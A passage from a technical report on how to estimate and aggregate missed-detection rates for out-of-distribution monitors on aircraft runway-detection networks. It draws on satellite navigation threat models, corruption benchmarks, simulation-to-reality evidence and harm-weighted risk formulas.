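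They also identify an easy mistake, which is to average a monitor's coverage (the share of errors it catches) across test conditions according to how common each condition is. Suppose that 90% of frames are clear, with an error in 0.1% of them and a coverage of 99%, and that 10% are hazy, with an error in 5% of them and a coverage of 50%. The weighted average is 94%, but the monitor catches only 57% of all errors, because most errors happen in haze. Multiplying the overall error rate by the 6% that apparently goes undetected would underestimate undetected errors by a factor of seven. In other cases the same method overestimates them, so the average is not a safe bound.

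This applies fully to an OOD detector's missed error rate, which depends on when the monitored network is wrong. The missed detection rate for a particular fault depends on the network only if the detector's score does. Dario and colleagues' detector measures brightness and similar quantities, so changing the network would not change its missed detection rate for a dirty lens. Daedalean's score comes from copies of the network, so retraining could change both rates.

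Popov and Strigini accept that some coverage figures measured in tests also apply in service. If engineers expose a computer to stronger radiation than it will meet in service, with the same mix of particles from the same directions, faults become more frequent but stay the same in kind. The measured coverage should then hold in service, provided that faults don't arrive so fast that they overlap. Design errors in software are the opposite extreme. Nobody knows the distribution of the errors that remain in a finished program, and there is no reason to expect planted errors to resemble them. The wrong outputs of a neural network seem closer to software errors, because they come from training and engineers can't produce more of them by increasing a physical cause such as radiation.

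### The threat model in satellite navigation

Aviation already has a missed detection requirement for a sensor that depends on the outside world. A satellite navigation receiver needs signals from at least four satellites to compute its position. If it receives more than four signals, it can check whether they agree, and a fault in one satellite tends to make them disagree.

The receiver standard DO-229 defines a miss by the position error, not the fault. A positioning failure occurs when the difference between true and indicated position exceeds an alert limit, which is 0.3 nautical miles horizontally for a non-precision approach. A missed alert is a positioning failure without a timely warning, and its probability must be at most 0.001. This report calls that probability a missed error rate. A satellite fault that moves the indicated position by ten metres doesn't count as a miss, even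 if the receiver fails to detect it.

The requirement applies to every arrangement of satellites, no matter which satellite causes the failure. The receiver therefore calculates how large a position error a fault in each satellite could cause while creating little disagreement, and uses the satellite with the largest error. It then computes the smallest error it can detect with the required probability. If that error is larger than the alert limit, the receiver warns the crew that it cannot guarantee the position.

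This worst case can be found without estimating which satellite fails most often or how large the faults are, but the calculation does require an overall fault rate. The United States government commits to at most one undetected major fault per satellite in 100,000 hours. With ten satellites in use, that is 10⁻⁴ per hour, and multiplying by 0.001 gives 10⁻⁷ per hour, the international limit for this kind of approach. The product λ × m works here because both numbers refer to a serious fault in one satellite.

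All of this depends on a threat model, an agreed description of what can go wrong. The history of the threat model for satellite-guided precision approaches shows how such a model can fail. In these approaches, a ground station at the airport measures the errors in the satellite signals and broadcasts corrections. The corrections work only if the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper atmosphere, delays the signals about equally at the station and at the aircraft. Normally the delay changes by a few millimetres per kilometre. During a solar storm it can change much faster, and engineers describe the storm's edge as a moving ramp with a slope, width and speed.

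Early versions of the American model relied largely on a storm in April 2000. Engineers then found slopes of up to 412 millimetres per kilometre in data from the storms of October and November 2003, and raised the model's maximum to 425. Researchers later measured slopes of about 850 in Brazil, nearer the magnetic equator, so stations there needed a different model. The error in a satellite's corrected distance is roughly the slope times an effective separation. For an aircraft 6 kilometres from the station and flying at 70 metres a second, this separation is about 20 kilometres, because the equipment averages its measurements over the previous 100 seconds. The worst-case error is then 8.5 metres with the American limit and 17 metres with the Brazilian slope.

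A station designed to the American model would have met its requirement under that model's assumptions but could have missed dangerous errors in Brazil. The model was still useful because its limits were given as numbers. When a measurement exceeded them, it was clear that the guarantee no longer held and which term to change.

### Faults in the camera and changes in the scene

A fault in a runway camera meets many of these conditions. In the notation of fault injection, F contains the faults and A contains normal approaches. The distribution Q for a given fault is the training distribution P with a known change applied to each image or sequence of images. An engineer can sample from Q by freezing, delaying or darkening recorded approaches. The result depends on which approaches the engineer chooses, since dirt matters only when it hides something, but the team can collect normal approaches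 in quantity.

The other conditions hold better for some faults than for others. Software can reproduce a frozen or half-missing frame exactly, and failure rates are often available for the electronics behind it. Dirt, condensation and defocus have neither calibrated severities nor credible rates, so a coverage figure that includes them is much weaker. Possenti and colleagues class dirt and rain as environmental and note that, strictly speaking, they are not sensor faults under ISO 26262.

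This approach doesn't work for changes in the scene because they can't be listed first. An engineer can go through a camera's parts and ask how each one breaks, but there is no similar list for the world in front of the camera. No known operation turns a normal approach into every unfamiliar runway, taxiway or construction site that the aircraft might meet. The rates of scene changes also depend on where the aircraft flies, and they can change when an airport repaints its markings. Injecting scenes at random would require a distribution to draw them from, and that distribution isn't available.

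As in the satellite method, a team working with scenes can set a limit on the position error and count a miss only when the error in the guidance exceeds it. The worst-case step is harder to carry over. The ionosphere, like a scene, is part of the outside world, but it affects the position through a signal delay, and a few numbers can bound how fast that delay changes. Nobody has found a comparably short description of how a scene can mislead a neural network.

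## Synthetic corruption suites

Nobody can list every change that might occur in a scene, so researchers often test detectors on a fixed set of artificial changes. A corruption suite applies degradations such as blur, fog and noise to ordinary test images, each at several severities. A team can use it to make thousands of abnormal images from ones it already has. The average result over these images can be mistaken for the single missed detection rate that a safety engineer wants.

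### What the average estimates

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the suite that most later ones build on. It has 15 corruptions: three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, snow, frost, fog, excess brightness, changed contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression. Each has five severities, so one photograph becomes 75 test images. Nobody has to label the new images, because the correct answer usually stays the same. For example, a blurred runway is still in the same place. The corruptions are meant to be common ones, and no adversary searches for the worst version of each.

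Let m_kl be the missed detection rate for corruption k at severity l. With K corruptions and L severities, the usual summary is

m_suite = (1/KL) Σₖ Σₗ m_kl.

This is the missed detection rate for one distribution Q, which is sampled by picking a normal image at random and applying one of the KL corruptions, each equally likely. Under this Q, heavy noise is as common as light fog, and two corruptions never occur together.

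Researchers also choose which severity levels to test. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, used only the third of the five levels because earlier researchers had judged the first too weak and the fifth too strong, while the BROAD benchmark used only the fifth.

### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues tested three runway monitors on a corruption suite. Their images come from LARD, a public dataset of landing approaches made mostly with Google Earth Studio. They kept only the 64% of its 12,212 synthetic training images that met their limits on the aircraft's position and attitude. They trained YOLOv5-n, a small and fast object detector, on images of 22 runways and validated it on images of five others. The 2,212 test images show 79 other runways.

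The monitors work in different ways:

- **Operating conditions:** an alarm if the aircraft is outside the permitted landing cone.
- **Input statistics:** an alarm if the image's brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges is extreme compared with the training images.
- **Model internals:** an alarm if values from the layer just before the network's output fall outside ranges recorded for correct detections in training.

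The paper reports a "residual hazard", the share of all images on which the output is wrong and no alarm sounds. The missed error rates below, calculated from the paper's tables, are the residual hazard with a monitor divided by the residual hazard without one. The rates on the unmodified test images are as follows.

| Monitor | Output wrong, no alarm | Output right, alarm | Missed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
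| None | 20.2% | 0% | 100% |
| Operating conditions | 15.6% | 15.9% | 77% |
| Input statistics | 16.1% | 15.0% | 80% |
| Model internals | 16.2% | 6.6% | 80% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 52% |

The input-statistics monitor raised an alarm on 19.1% of these images. A monitor that raised alarms at random at the same rate would miss about 81% of the errors, so this one did hardly better than chance on ordinary images. The model-internals monitor caught about as many errors with fewer than half the false alarms. Together, the three monitors still missed half of the errors and rejected 39% of the correct outputs.

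Dario and colleagues then applied five of Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruptions to all 2,212 images, at three severities each. They left out the operating-conditions monitor, which does not use the image. The next table gives the missed error rates of the input-statistics monitor. The last row and column pool the images, so each rate there is the total number of missed errors divided by the total number of errors.

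| Missed error rate | Mildest | Middle | Severest | All three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 15% | 1% | 0% | 4% |
| Defocus blur | 70% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Fog | 63% | 24% | 4% | 29% |
| Frosted blur | 81% | 85% | 30% | 63% |
| Gaussian noise | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **All five** | **43%** | **19%** | **5%** | **18%** |

The zeros for Gaussian noise are weak evidence that the monitor can tell errors from correct outputs. At the mildest level, it raised an alarm on 99.8% of the noisy images, although the network had located the runway correctly on 68% of them. Across all 15 conditions, it caught 82% of the errors but also rejected 71% of the correct outputs. Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for corrupted images, arguing that such corruptions are rare in practice. However, they conclude that the monitors currently reject too many correct outputs for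 use in a safety-critical system.

Frosted blur imitates a view through frosted glass. At the middle severity, the network's errors rose from 20.2% of images to 38.6%, but the monitor's alarms stayed at about 19%, the same as on unmodified images. The monitor probably missed the corruption because this blur shuffles neighbouring pixels, which barely changes the overall brightness or saturation and may create about as many edges as it removes. Defocus blur, by contrast, removes edges, and from the middle severity upwards the monitor caught every error that defocus blur caused.

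The model-internals monitor missed 81% of the errors in the suite, and 94% of the errors under the heaviest noise. The two monitors had seemed equally good at catching errors on unmodified images, but they differed greatly on the suite.

### One experiment, many averages

The same results support very different headline figures, depending on how one combines them.

| Images included | Missed error rate |
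|---|---|
| Severest level only | 5% |
| All 15 conditions, pooled | 18% |
| All 15 conditions, as an average of 15 separate rates | 25% |
| All conditions except noise, pooled | 25% |
| Mildest level only | 43% |
| Frosted blur only | 63% |
| 99% unmodified images, 1% from the suite | 78% |
| Unmodified images only | 80% |

Each figure is correct for its own mixture of images. Pooling gives 18% instead of 25% because it weights conditions that cause more errors more heavily. The heaviest noise causes 13% of all the errors in the suite, and the monitor misses none of them.

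The 78% applies if one image in a hundred is corrupted and all 15 conditions are equally likely. Almost all errors then occur on ordinary images, where the monitor performs poorly, so its good results on corrupted images hardly affect the overall rate. An assessor who applied the pooled 18% to this mixture would underestimate the undetected errors by a factor of more than four.

Random sampling error is small compared with the difference between 5% and 80%. If the 2,212 images in one condition were independent, the 95% margin of error on a missed detection rate would be about two percentage points. The true margin is wider because many images show the same runway, but it is unlikely to approach that difference.

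### Whether synthetic results predict natural ones

Reweighting can correct the mixture of conditions, but each rate must also be right for the real condition it represents. Early studies of image classifiers gave reasons to doubt that rates measured on synthetic corruptions meet this requirement. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that robustness to synthetic shifts often behaves differently from robustness to natural ones. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) described the existing evidence as conflicting and proposed a way to select corruptions. The selected sets predicted natural robustness better than existing suites, which suggests that the choice of corruptions was part of the problem.

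Agnihotri and colleagues made a more direct comparison, using networks trained on Cityscapes, a set of photographs of city streets, to label every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. They scored each network on artificially corrupted Cityscapes images and on ACDC, a set of real photographs taken at night and in rain, snow and fog. They then calculated how well the two sets of scores correlated across the networks.

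| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All 15, averaged | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

They conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy overall, though not for every type. The fog result is discouraging for a runway monitor, because scores in synthetic fog account for only about 12% of the variation in scores in real fog (a correlation of 0.35), and synthetic frost was a better guide to real fog than synthetic fog was. The poor result for night is less surprising, since the brightness corruption makes images lighter.

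Even a high correlation between synthetic and real scores supports only a ranking of the networks, while a safety assessment needs their absolute scores. If every network scored exactly 20 points lower in real snow than in synthetic snow, the correlation would be perfect, but every synthetic score would be 20 points too high. The study measured the networks' accuracy, and a detector's missed detections may behave differently.

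A corruption's severity level can be hard to interpret. For example, in real fog, objects lose contrast with distance. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset, models this effect and defines its three fog levels by visibility, at about 165, 100 and 50 metres. If visibility V is the distance at which contrast falls to 5%, an object at distance d keeps a fraction exp(−3d/V) of its contrast. At a visibility of 5 kilometres, a runway keeps about 4% of its contrast from 3 nautical miles away and 55% from 1 kilometre. Hendrycks and Dietterich's fog adds haze to the whole image regardless of distance, so none of its levels matches the same weather throughout an approach.

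Real bad weather also changes more than the air in front of the camera. *S2R-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) pairs recordings from about 700 kilometres of winter driving in and around Beijing with simulated versions of the same conditions, and reports noticeable differences between the two. In real snow, for example, ice and droplets can block the sensors and snow covers parked cars, effects that existing benchmarks leave out.

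#### Evidence from runway images

In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tested runway detectors on photographs that an Airbus camera aircraft took on approaches to American airports. They trained one detector on 1,000 real daytime photographs and tested it on 200 daytime and 200 night photographs of other airports. Its average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards finding runways and placing boxes accurately, was 58.6 by day and 15.2 at night. A detector trained only on images from the flight simulator X-Plane 12, half of them at night, scored 57.6 by day and 43.2 at night. Adding real daytime photographs to the simulator images raised the daytime score to as much as 67.5 but left the night score at about 43.

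Training on the simulated night images helped so much that they must have had much in common with real ones. But all the tests used real photographs, so the experiment does not show whether a test on simulated night images would have predicted the fall to 15.2.

Simulators also differ from each other. In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) rendered approaches to the same airports with two flight simulators and three virtual globes, such as Google Earth. A detector trained only on images from one of the simulators, X-Plane, did well on other X-Plane images but poorly on images from the other four sources. However, poor transfer between simulators does not prove poor transfer to reality. Chigot and colleagues trained a detector only on daytime X-Plane images, and on real daytime photographs it matched their detector trained on real photographs. They suggest that earlier training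 on everyday photographs helped it.

This matters for testing weather because virtual globes cannot produce clouds or changing weather, as Bougacha and colleagues point out. If engineers train an OOD detector on Google Earth images and test it on foggy approaches from a flight simulator, the detector may raise an alarm because of the simulator's textures, which would make its missed detection rate for fog look too low. Testing it on clear images from the same simulator would expose the problem.

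A realistic appearance does not rule out such effects. In *PASS*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a simulator for developing camera-based landing systems and warn that plausible images do not establish that an error model developed in simulation applies to real flight. They distinguish image similarity from the ability to predict performance, which one can check only by running the same system on simulated and real data. Other results support this distinction. In *FogDrive*, two standard measures of image similarity did not predict how well a network detected objects after software removed the fog. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) cites similar findings for software that makes simulated images look real. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) recommends comparing artificial rain itself with real rain and also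 checking whether it degrades perception in the same pattern.

#### Evidence from the road

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) asked whether results on recorded images predict what happens when a vehicle acts on a network's output. They applied 41 camera corruptions to 3,840 recorded images and measured how much each one changed the network's steering commands. They then took the corruptions that ran fast enough for live use and applied them to the camera feed of a Volkswagen Passat while the network steered it along a city street at 20 kilometres an hour.

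The steering error on recorded images had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the failure rate on the road. None of the five worst combinations of corruption and severity on recorded images was among the five worst on the road. Artificial raindrops caused more than twice the average steering error of JPEG compression on recorded images, but on the road the car completed the route with the heaviest raindrops and failed at the three highest levels of compression. Both tests used synthetic corruptions, so this gap does not include any difference between synthetic and natural conditions. A landing system also acts on a sequence of outputs, and a missed error rate calculated from separate images does not show whether the errors accumulate.

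The same study has some of the best evidence for suites. Lambertenghi and colleagues retrained the network on corrupted images, then tested both versions on the route with real mud on the windscreen, raindrops, sun glare and a wet road, three times in each condition. The original network completed one of its 12 runs and the retrained network completed all 12. They note that the corruptions were simple and did not closely match the real effects. The test used one car on one street, where the network had also trained, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

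Other driving studies give suites some support. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) ran more than 10,000 simulated scenarios and a few experiments with a physical vehicle, and found that perception degraded in the real tests as the researchers expected from the simulations. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that adding virtual objects to real sensor data reproduced real failures better than full simulation did. But engineers from several companies reported in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) that a simulator good enough for testing a vehicle's planning may be unsuitable for testing its perception, because lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour are hard to reproduce.

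Simulated conditions seem realistic enough to improve a network and often to rank networks, but none of these studies shows that a missed detection rate measured on synthetic images equals the rate in the corresponding real condition.

### Tuning to a known suite

Developers can make a suite's figure misleading by using the suite during development. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) found that training image classifiers on altered images helps mainly when some of those images resemble the test corruptions. The researchers then created new corruptions that looked different from the standard ones, and methods designed to improve robustness did significantly worse on them.

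The same can happen to an OOD detector. Suppose Dario and colleagues saw the results for frosted blur and added a check that caught every error this blur causes. The pooled missed error rate would fall from 18% to 7%, but the new check might do nothing for a scratched lens or smoke. Before the change, the frosted blur result gave some evidence of how the monitor handles degradations it wasn't designed for, but it no longer would.

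In the actual experiment, the team set the monitor's limits from training images alone, so they did not tune it directly on the corruptions. There is still a subtler overlap, because one of the four properties is brightness and one of the five corruptions changes brightness. A detector and a suite can be based on the same assumptions about what goes wrong even if nobody tunes one to the other.

Teams can reduce the problem by reserving some types of corruption for the final test. Reserving other images with the same corruptions is not enough, because a detector that has learned to spot frosted blur will spot it in new photographs too. The reserved types also stop being an independent test once developers use the results to adjust the detector.

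### Corruptions that hide unfamiliar objects

Suites usually corrupt normal images, but corrupting an already abnormal image does not always make it easier to detect. *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning* (Song, Sehwag and colleagues, 2020) showed this by applying 22 corruptions to images that were already out-of-distribution for a classifier of small photographs, with the detectors set to a 5% false alarm rate.

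The Mahalanobis distance missed 10.8% and 7.3% of the uncorrupted images in two sets of photographs. Blur and geometric changes raised these rates to very roughly 50% and 40%. One plausible explanation is that blur removes the fine detail that made some photographs look unfamiliar. On two other sets, the same changes slightly lowered the miss rate.

A detector might therefore flag a car park in clear weather and a runway in haze, yet accept a car park in haze. A suite that corrupts only runway images would not include that last case. The missed detection rate for car parks in haze can be higher than the rate for either of the other two cases, so an assessor cannot infer a safe upper limit for it from those rates.

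### How a safety assessment could use a suite

The best argument for suites is that they can show a detector is bad. The 85% missed error rate for frosted blur doesn't depend on how often frosted blur occurs. If the camera's cover could plausibly become scratched or iced in a similar way, the engineers have found a weakness to investigate. In any list of conditions that includes this one, the highest missed error rate is at least 85%, apart from sampling error. Good results are less conclusive, because the suite may omit the worst condition.

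Suites are also repeatable. Two teams can run the same corruptions on the same images and compare their detectors, or one team can repeat the test each time it retrains its network. Because each corrupted image has an unmodified original, a team can attribute a new error to the corruption. Many of the corruptions also have physical causes, such as a lens out of focus or electronic noise. These properties make a suite a good regression test and an easy way to reject weak designs, even if its average missed detection rate doesn't predict the rate in flight.

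Using the average as an estimate of the missed detection rate in service would require more:

- **Measured frequencies.** The team needs to know how often each condition occurs at each severity, in the places where the aircraft will fly. Weather records could provide this for fog if the suite defines its levels by visibility. For a missed error rate, the team also has to account for how often the network is wrong in each condition. Stratified fault injection uses the same kind of weighting for hardware faults.
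- **Validated realism.** The team has to compare the detector's misses in simulated and real examples of the same condition. Showing with 95% confidence that it misses less than 5% of images in real fog takes at least 59 independent images without a miss. Images from one approach are too similar to count separately, so this means roughly 59 foggy approaches. For a limit of 1%, it means 299.
- **A detector that nobody tuned on the suite.** The final test should use types of corruption that played no part in choosing the score, the threshold or the training images.

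A team that meets the second condition already has real data, but it could still use the suite to extend the result to fog densities and airports between those it has flown, if the simulated and real rates agree wherever both exist. For rarer conditions, such as volcanic ash on the lens, the team may never collect enough approaches to check whether the rates agree.

Even then, the figure applies only to the conditions in the suite. The unlisted share w₀, which includes unfamiliar scenes and combinations of conditions, remains unknown.

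## Weighting by likelihood and severity

A corruption suite gives heavy noise and light fog equal weight, although they may differ greatly in how often they occur and how dangerous they are. A safety engineer could take both into account. Let pᵢ be the share of abnormal inputs that belong to kind i, hᵢ the average harm of missing one, and bᵢ the detector's missed detection rate on that kind. The weighted figure is

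m = Σᵢ pᵢhᵢbᵢ / Σᵢ pᵢhᵢ.

Without a detector, an abnormal input would cause an average harm of Σ pᵢhᵢ. With one, the average falls to Σ pᵢhᵢbᵢ if an alarm always prevents the harm, so m is the share of the harm that remains.

The risk can be high even when m is low. Suppose an aircraft starts flying where sandstorms are common, and the detector catches 99% of them. Then m falls, because sandstorms now make up much of the weight, but the undetected harm increases. To compare the risk with a tolerable level, the engineer needs λ Σ pᵢhᵢbᵢ, where λ is the rate of abnormal inputs.

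Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed a similar calculation for individual inputs. They score the safety of everything that follows from the network's output on input x. Let R*(x) be this score if the output is perfect, and R(x) the score for the real network with its monitor. The residual hazard is

∫ p(x) (R*(x) − R(x)) dx,

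where p(x) is the likelihood of x in service. The safety gain is the hazard that the monitor removes. The two add up to the hazard of the network without a monitor, so the residual hazard divided by this sum corresponds to m. Dario and colleagues' residual hazard for runway detection is a simple case, in which every wrong output without an alarm has a harm of 1 and everything else has a harm of 0.

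### Where the numbers come from

Weather records can supply the likelihood pᵢ of fog, and failure data can supply it for some camera faults. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the main American guidance on system safety for large aeroplanes, counts weather and runway conditions as external events that an assessment must consider. Its definition of external events excludes sabotage, so it gives no rate for adversarial inputs, which also have no stable frequency. Guerin and colleagues replace p(x) with a labelled test set that they assume is representative, and warn that a real assessment would need to justify this assumption strongly.

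Engineers can derive the harm, hᵢ, from the system's hazard analysis. Hodge and colleagues describe a process in which a team identifies how a learned component could contribute to each hazard and sets the component's safety requirements accordingly. The same type of error can have very different consequences. In an example from Guerin and colleagues, a car that reads a 30 speed limit as 20 is in much less danger than one that reads a stop sign as a 30 speed limit.

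Aviation hazard analyses rank events by severity as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, but the ranking does not specify how many hazardous events are as bad as one catastrophic event. The FAA's allowed probability drops by a factor of 100 from major to hazardous and again from hazardous to catastrophic. The FAA presents these figures as limits on probability, not measurements of harm, so using them to assign harms of 1, 100 and 10,000 would be an assumption.

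A simulation can replace some of this judgment. Guerin and colleagues ran 53 simulated drives in which a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars while smoke, sun flare or another disturbance degraded the camera image. A monitor stopped the car when the image lost contrast or when detected objects appeared implausibly. It missed 24% of the hazard when they counted frames with detection errors, but 50% when they counted collisions. The loss of availability also rose, from 6.5% of frames in the first analysis to 80% in the second, because one false alarm ended a drive.

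**Missed detection rates.** The bᵢ come from tests, which have the problems described in earlier sections. Another problem arises when a single hᵢ covers both mild and severe cases. Suppose that 90% of sensor faults have a harm of 1 and 10% have a harm of 91, for an average of 10. If the detector misses every severe fault and 11% of the mild ones, its missed detection rate is 20%. The formula then gives a remaining harm of 10 × 0.2 = 2 per fault, but the true figure is 9.2. Splitting the kind into mild and severe faults fixes this but requires measuring two more rates.

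The formula also leaves out any harm that alarms cause. In another of Guerin and colleagues' experiments, a drone had to choose an emergency landing zone in a city, and a monitor checked the candidates. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when the researchers scored each candidate separately, but only 34% when they scored the safety of the zone where the drone would finally land. If the monitor rejects a good zone and no other is available, the drone opens its parachute wherever it is. A false alarm during an automatic landing could be similarly dangerous if nobody on board can land the aircraft.

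### An invented example

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Kind of abnormal input | p | h | b | p × h | p × h × b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near shift | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.360 |
| Far shift | 0.30 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.015 |
| Sensor fault | 0.09 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.180 |
| Adversarial input | 0.01 | 100 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.950 |
| **Total** | **1.00** | | | **2.80** | **1.505** |

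If the engineer weights only by frequency, the average missed detection rate is 0.40. Weighting by harm as well gives m = 1.505/2.80 = 0.54. Adversarial inputs are 1% of the abnormal inputs but account for 63% of the undetected harm.

If adversarial inputs make up 0.1% of abnormal inputs instead of 1%, and near shifts make up the difference, the frequency average is still 0.40, but m falls to 0.34. The detector and all four missed detection rates are the same, so the change comes entirely from the assumed share of adversarial inputs, which nobody can measure. Lowering the harm assigned to an adversarial input from 100 to 10 instead would also give 0.34. Excluding adversarial inputs and leaving them to the security assessment gives 0.31.

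Some weights matter less than this. A small change in one weight moves m in proportion to bᵢ − m, the difference between that kind's rate and the average. Doubling the weight on near shifts, whose rate is 0.60, raises m only from 0.54 to 0.55, while doubling the weight on adversarial inputs raises it to 0.65. The team can therefore work out which weights need to be accurate before it spends money on measuring them.

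If the team knows nothing about the weights, the tests show only that m lies between the smallest b and the largest, here 0.05 and 0.95. Partial knowledge narrows the range. For example, if the team can show that no kind carries more than half the total weight, m must be between 0.125 and 0.775. That range is still far too wide for a safety calculation, but it requires much weaker assumptions than a single number does.

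### Kinds of input that nobody listed

The example assumes that the four kinds include everything. Let u be the share of the total weight p × h that belongs to kinds outside the list, and let m be the weighted figure for the listed kinds. As with w₀, the unlisted share of all abnormal inputs, the worst case is that the detector misses everything unlisted, so the share of harm that remains is at most

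u + (1 − u)m.

A u of 1% hardly matters when m = 0.54, because it raises the bound only from 0.538 to 0.542, but the same u matters a great deal for a good detector. To claim that at most 0.001 of the harm remains, the team must show that u is below 0.001 even if the detector never misses a listed input. If m is 0.0005, u can be no more than about 0.0005.

The share u can also be much larger than w₀. In the example above, if one abnormal input in 1,000 is unlisted and each unlisted input has a harm of 100, u is about 3.4%, because the listed inputs have an average harm of only 2.8.

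#### Estimating the remainder

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, dealt with this problem for nuclear reactors. Critics of a large American reactor study were worried about accidents its analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a category called "other" to the list and estimating its frequency with Bayes' theorem, like that of any other accident, using the evidence that no such accident had happened in all the years of operation so far. They also pointed out that the critics' objection cannot settle the choice between building reactors and doing something else, since the alternatives have unlisted accidents too. Similarly, human pilots can meet situations that no training syllabus includes.

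A weakness in their evidence is that analysts add each unforeseen accident to the list after it happens, so the "other" category always has a record of zero accidents. A fleet that had found ten new kinds of hazard in the past year would have the same record as a fleet that had found none, although the first fleet probably has more left to find.

Good–Turing estimation uses a team's record of abnormal events to estimate the probability that the next one will be of a new type. If the team has recorded n events and sorted them into types, and f₁ types have occurred exactly once, the estimate is f₁/n. This is the fraction of recorded events that would have been new to someone who had seen all the others, because an event's type is missing from the rest of the record only if it occurred exactly once.

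*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper limit to go with this estimate. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chance of a new type is no more than

f₁/n + (1 + √2) √(ln(4/δ)/n).

With 1,000 events and 20 types that occurred once, the estimate is 2%, but the 95% upper limit is 18%. Even if every type had occurred at least twice, the team would need about 25.5 million events to lower the limit to 0.1%. The paper tests such limits by drawing repeated samples from 4,961 recorded sessions in the SWE-Chat dataset, for which the true probability can be calculated exactly. Nobody can check a limit for runway images this way, because there is no complete population of approaches to draw from.

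A team can do better by fixing its list first and then collecting new events. If it records 2,995 independent abnormal events, which is plausible for a large fleet, and all of them are on the list, it can be 95% confident that less than 0.1% of such events are unlisted. However, this result limits how often unlisted events occur, not their share of the harm. If an unlisted event could have a harm of 100, as in the example, keeping u below 0.001 requires about 107,000 events, all of them on the list. The team also has to choose the figure of 100 without knowing what the unlisted events are.

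Several other difficulties make the estimate too optimistic:

- **Unnoticed events.** A log contains only events that somebody or something noticed. An abnormal image that raised no alarm and caused no obvious error never enters it, and missed inputs are the ones that matter here.
- **Broad categories.** If the list contains a kind called "unusual object near the runway", almost nothing will count as new, but the missed detection rate for that kind will mean very little. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) partly addresses this by estimating how much of a system's use falls on conditions with too few examples, as well as on conditions with none.
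- **Change.** The estimate assumes that future events come from the same distribution as past ones. New routes, new airport lighting or a new camera can all break this assumption.

The number of rare hazards matters most. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes a heavy-tailed distribution, in which there are very many hazards and each is very rare. Suppose 10,000 unlisted types each account for one in 100,000 abnormal events, or 10% of abnormal events in total. After 10,000 events, the team will have seen about 950 of these types, but the rest will still account for 9% of events. It would take about 460,000 events to reduce this to 0.1%. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) concludes that in such a case it may be economically infeasible to find enough of the unknown hazards, even if all the evidence about known ones is good.

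The alternative is to argue that u is small. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) suggests a "coverage argument" that safety-relevant cases are very likely to be known ones or similar to known ones, so errors on other cases do not affect safety. This is reasonable for a component with a narrow task in a controlled place. To support a claim of 0.001, though, the known and similar cases must carry more than 99.9% of the weight, and the estimates above suggest how much data is needed to show that. The rate at which new hazards appear in service is more useful for showing that u is too large. Three new types among the first 100 abnormal events would be enough to reject a claim that only 0.1% are unlisted.

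### Why aviation does not average across severities

The FAA guidance limits the probability of each failure condition according to its severity. A major condition must be "remote", a hazardous one "extremely remote" and a catastrophic one "extremely improbable", and each term has its own numerical range. An average across severities can be low even when one condition exceeds its limit.

The next table shows this with two invented detectors. Each entry is the rate of undetected events divided by the limit for that severity, so anything above 1 fails.

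| Severity | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Hazardous | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Catastrophic | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| **Sum** | **2.7** | **2.2** |

Detector A meets every limit, while Detector B allows twice as many catastrophic events as permitted but has the lower sum. The sum is a harm-weighted total in which each severity's harm is inversely proportional to its limit, so even weights taken directly from the limits favour the detector that exceeds one. A sum below 1 would guarantee that a detector meets all three limits, but m is only a ratio, so an assessor cannot tell from it whether any limit is met.

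The guidance also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophic condition. Designers must assume that any single component will fail during a flight, however improbable that is. No average can represent this rule, because a low probability does not compensate for breaking it.

An engineer can add up the contributions of different causes, using their frequencies and miss rates, as long as they lead to the same failure condition. For example, the limit on misleading guidance without a warning applies to the total from fog, dirty lenses and all other causes.

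Kaplan and Garrick object to averages more generally, because multiplying probability by consequence can give a rare disaster the same weight as a frequent nuisance, which they consider clearly wrong. They prefer a curve that shows, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much damage. Such a curve works for the earlier example, where the entries are shares of all abnormal inputs.

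| Undetected inputs with a harm of at least | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial share of 1% | 40.3% | 2.8% | 0.95% |
| Adversarial share of 0.1% | 39.9% | 1.9% | 0.095% |

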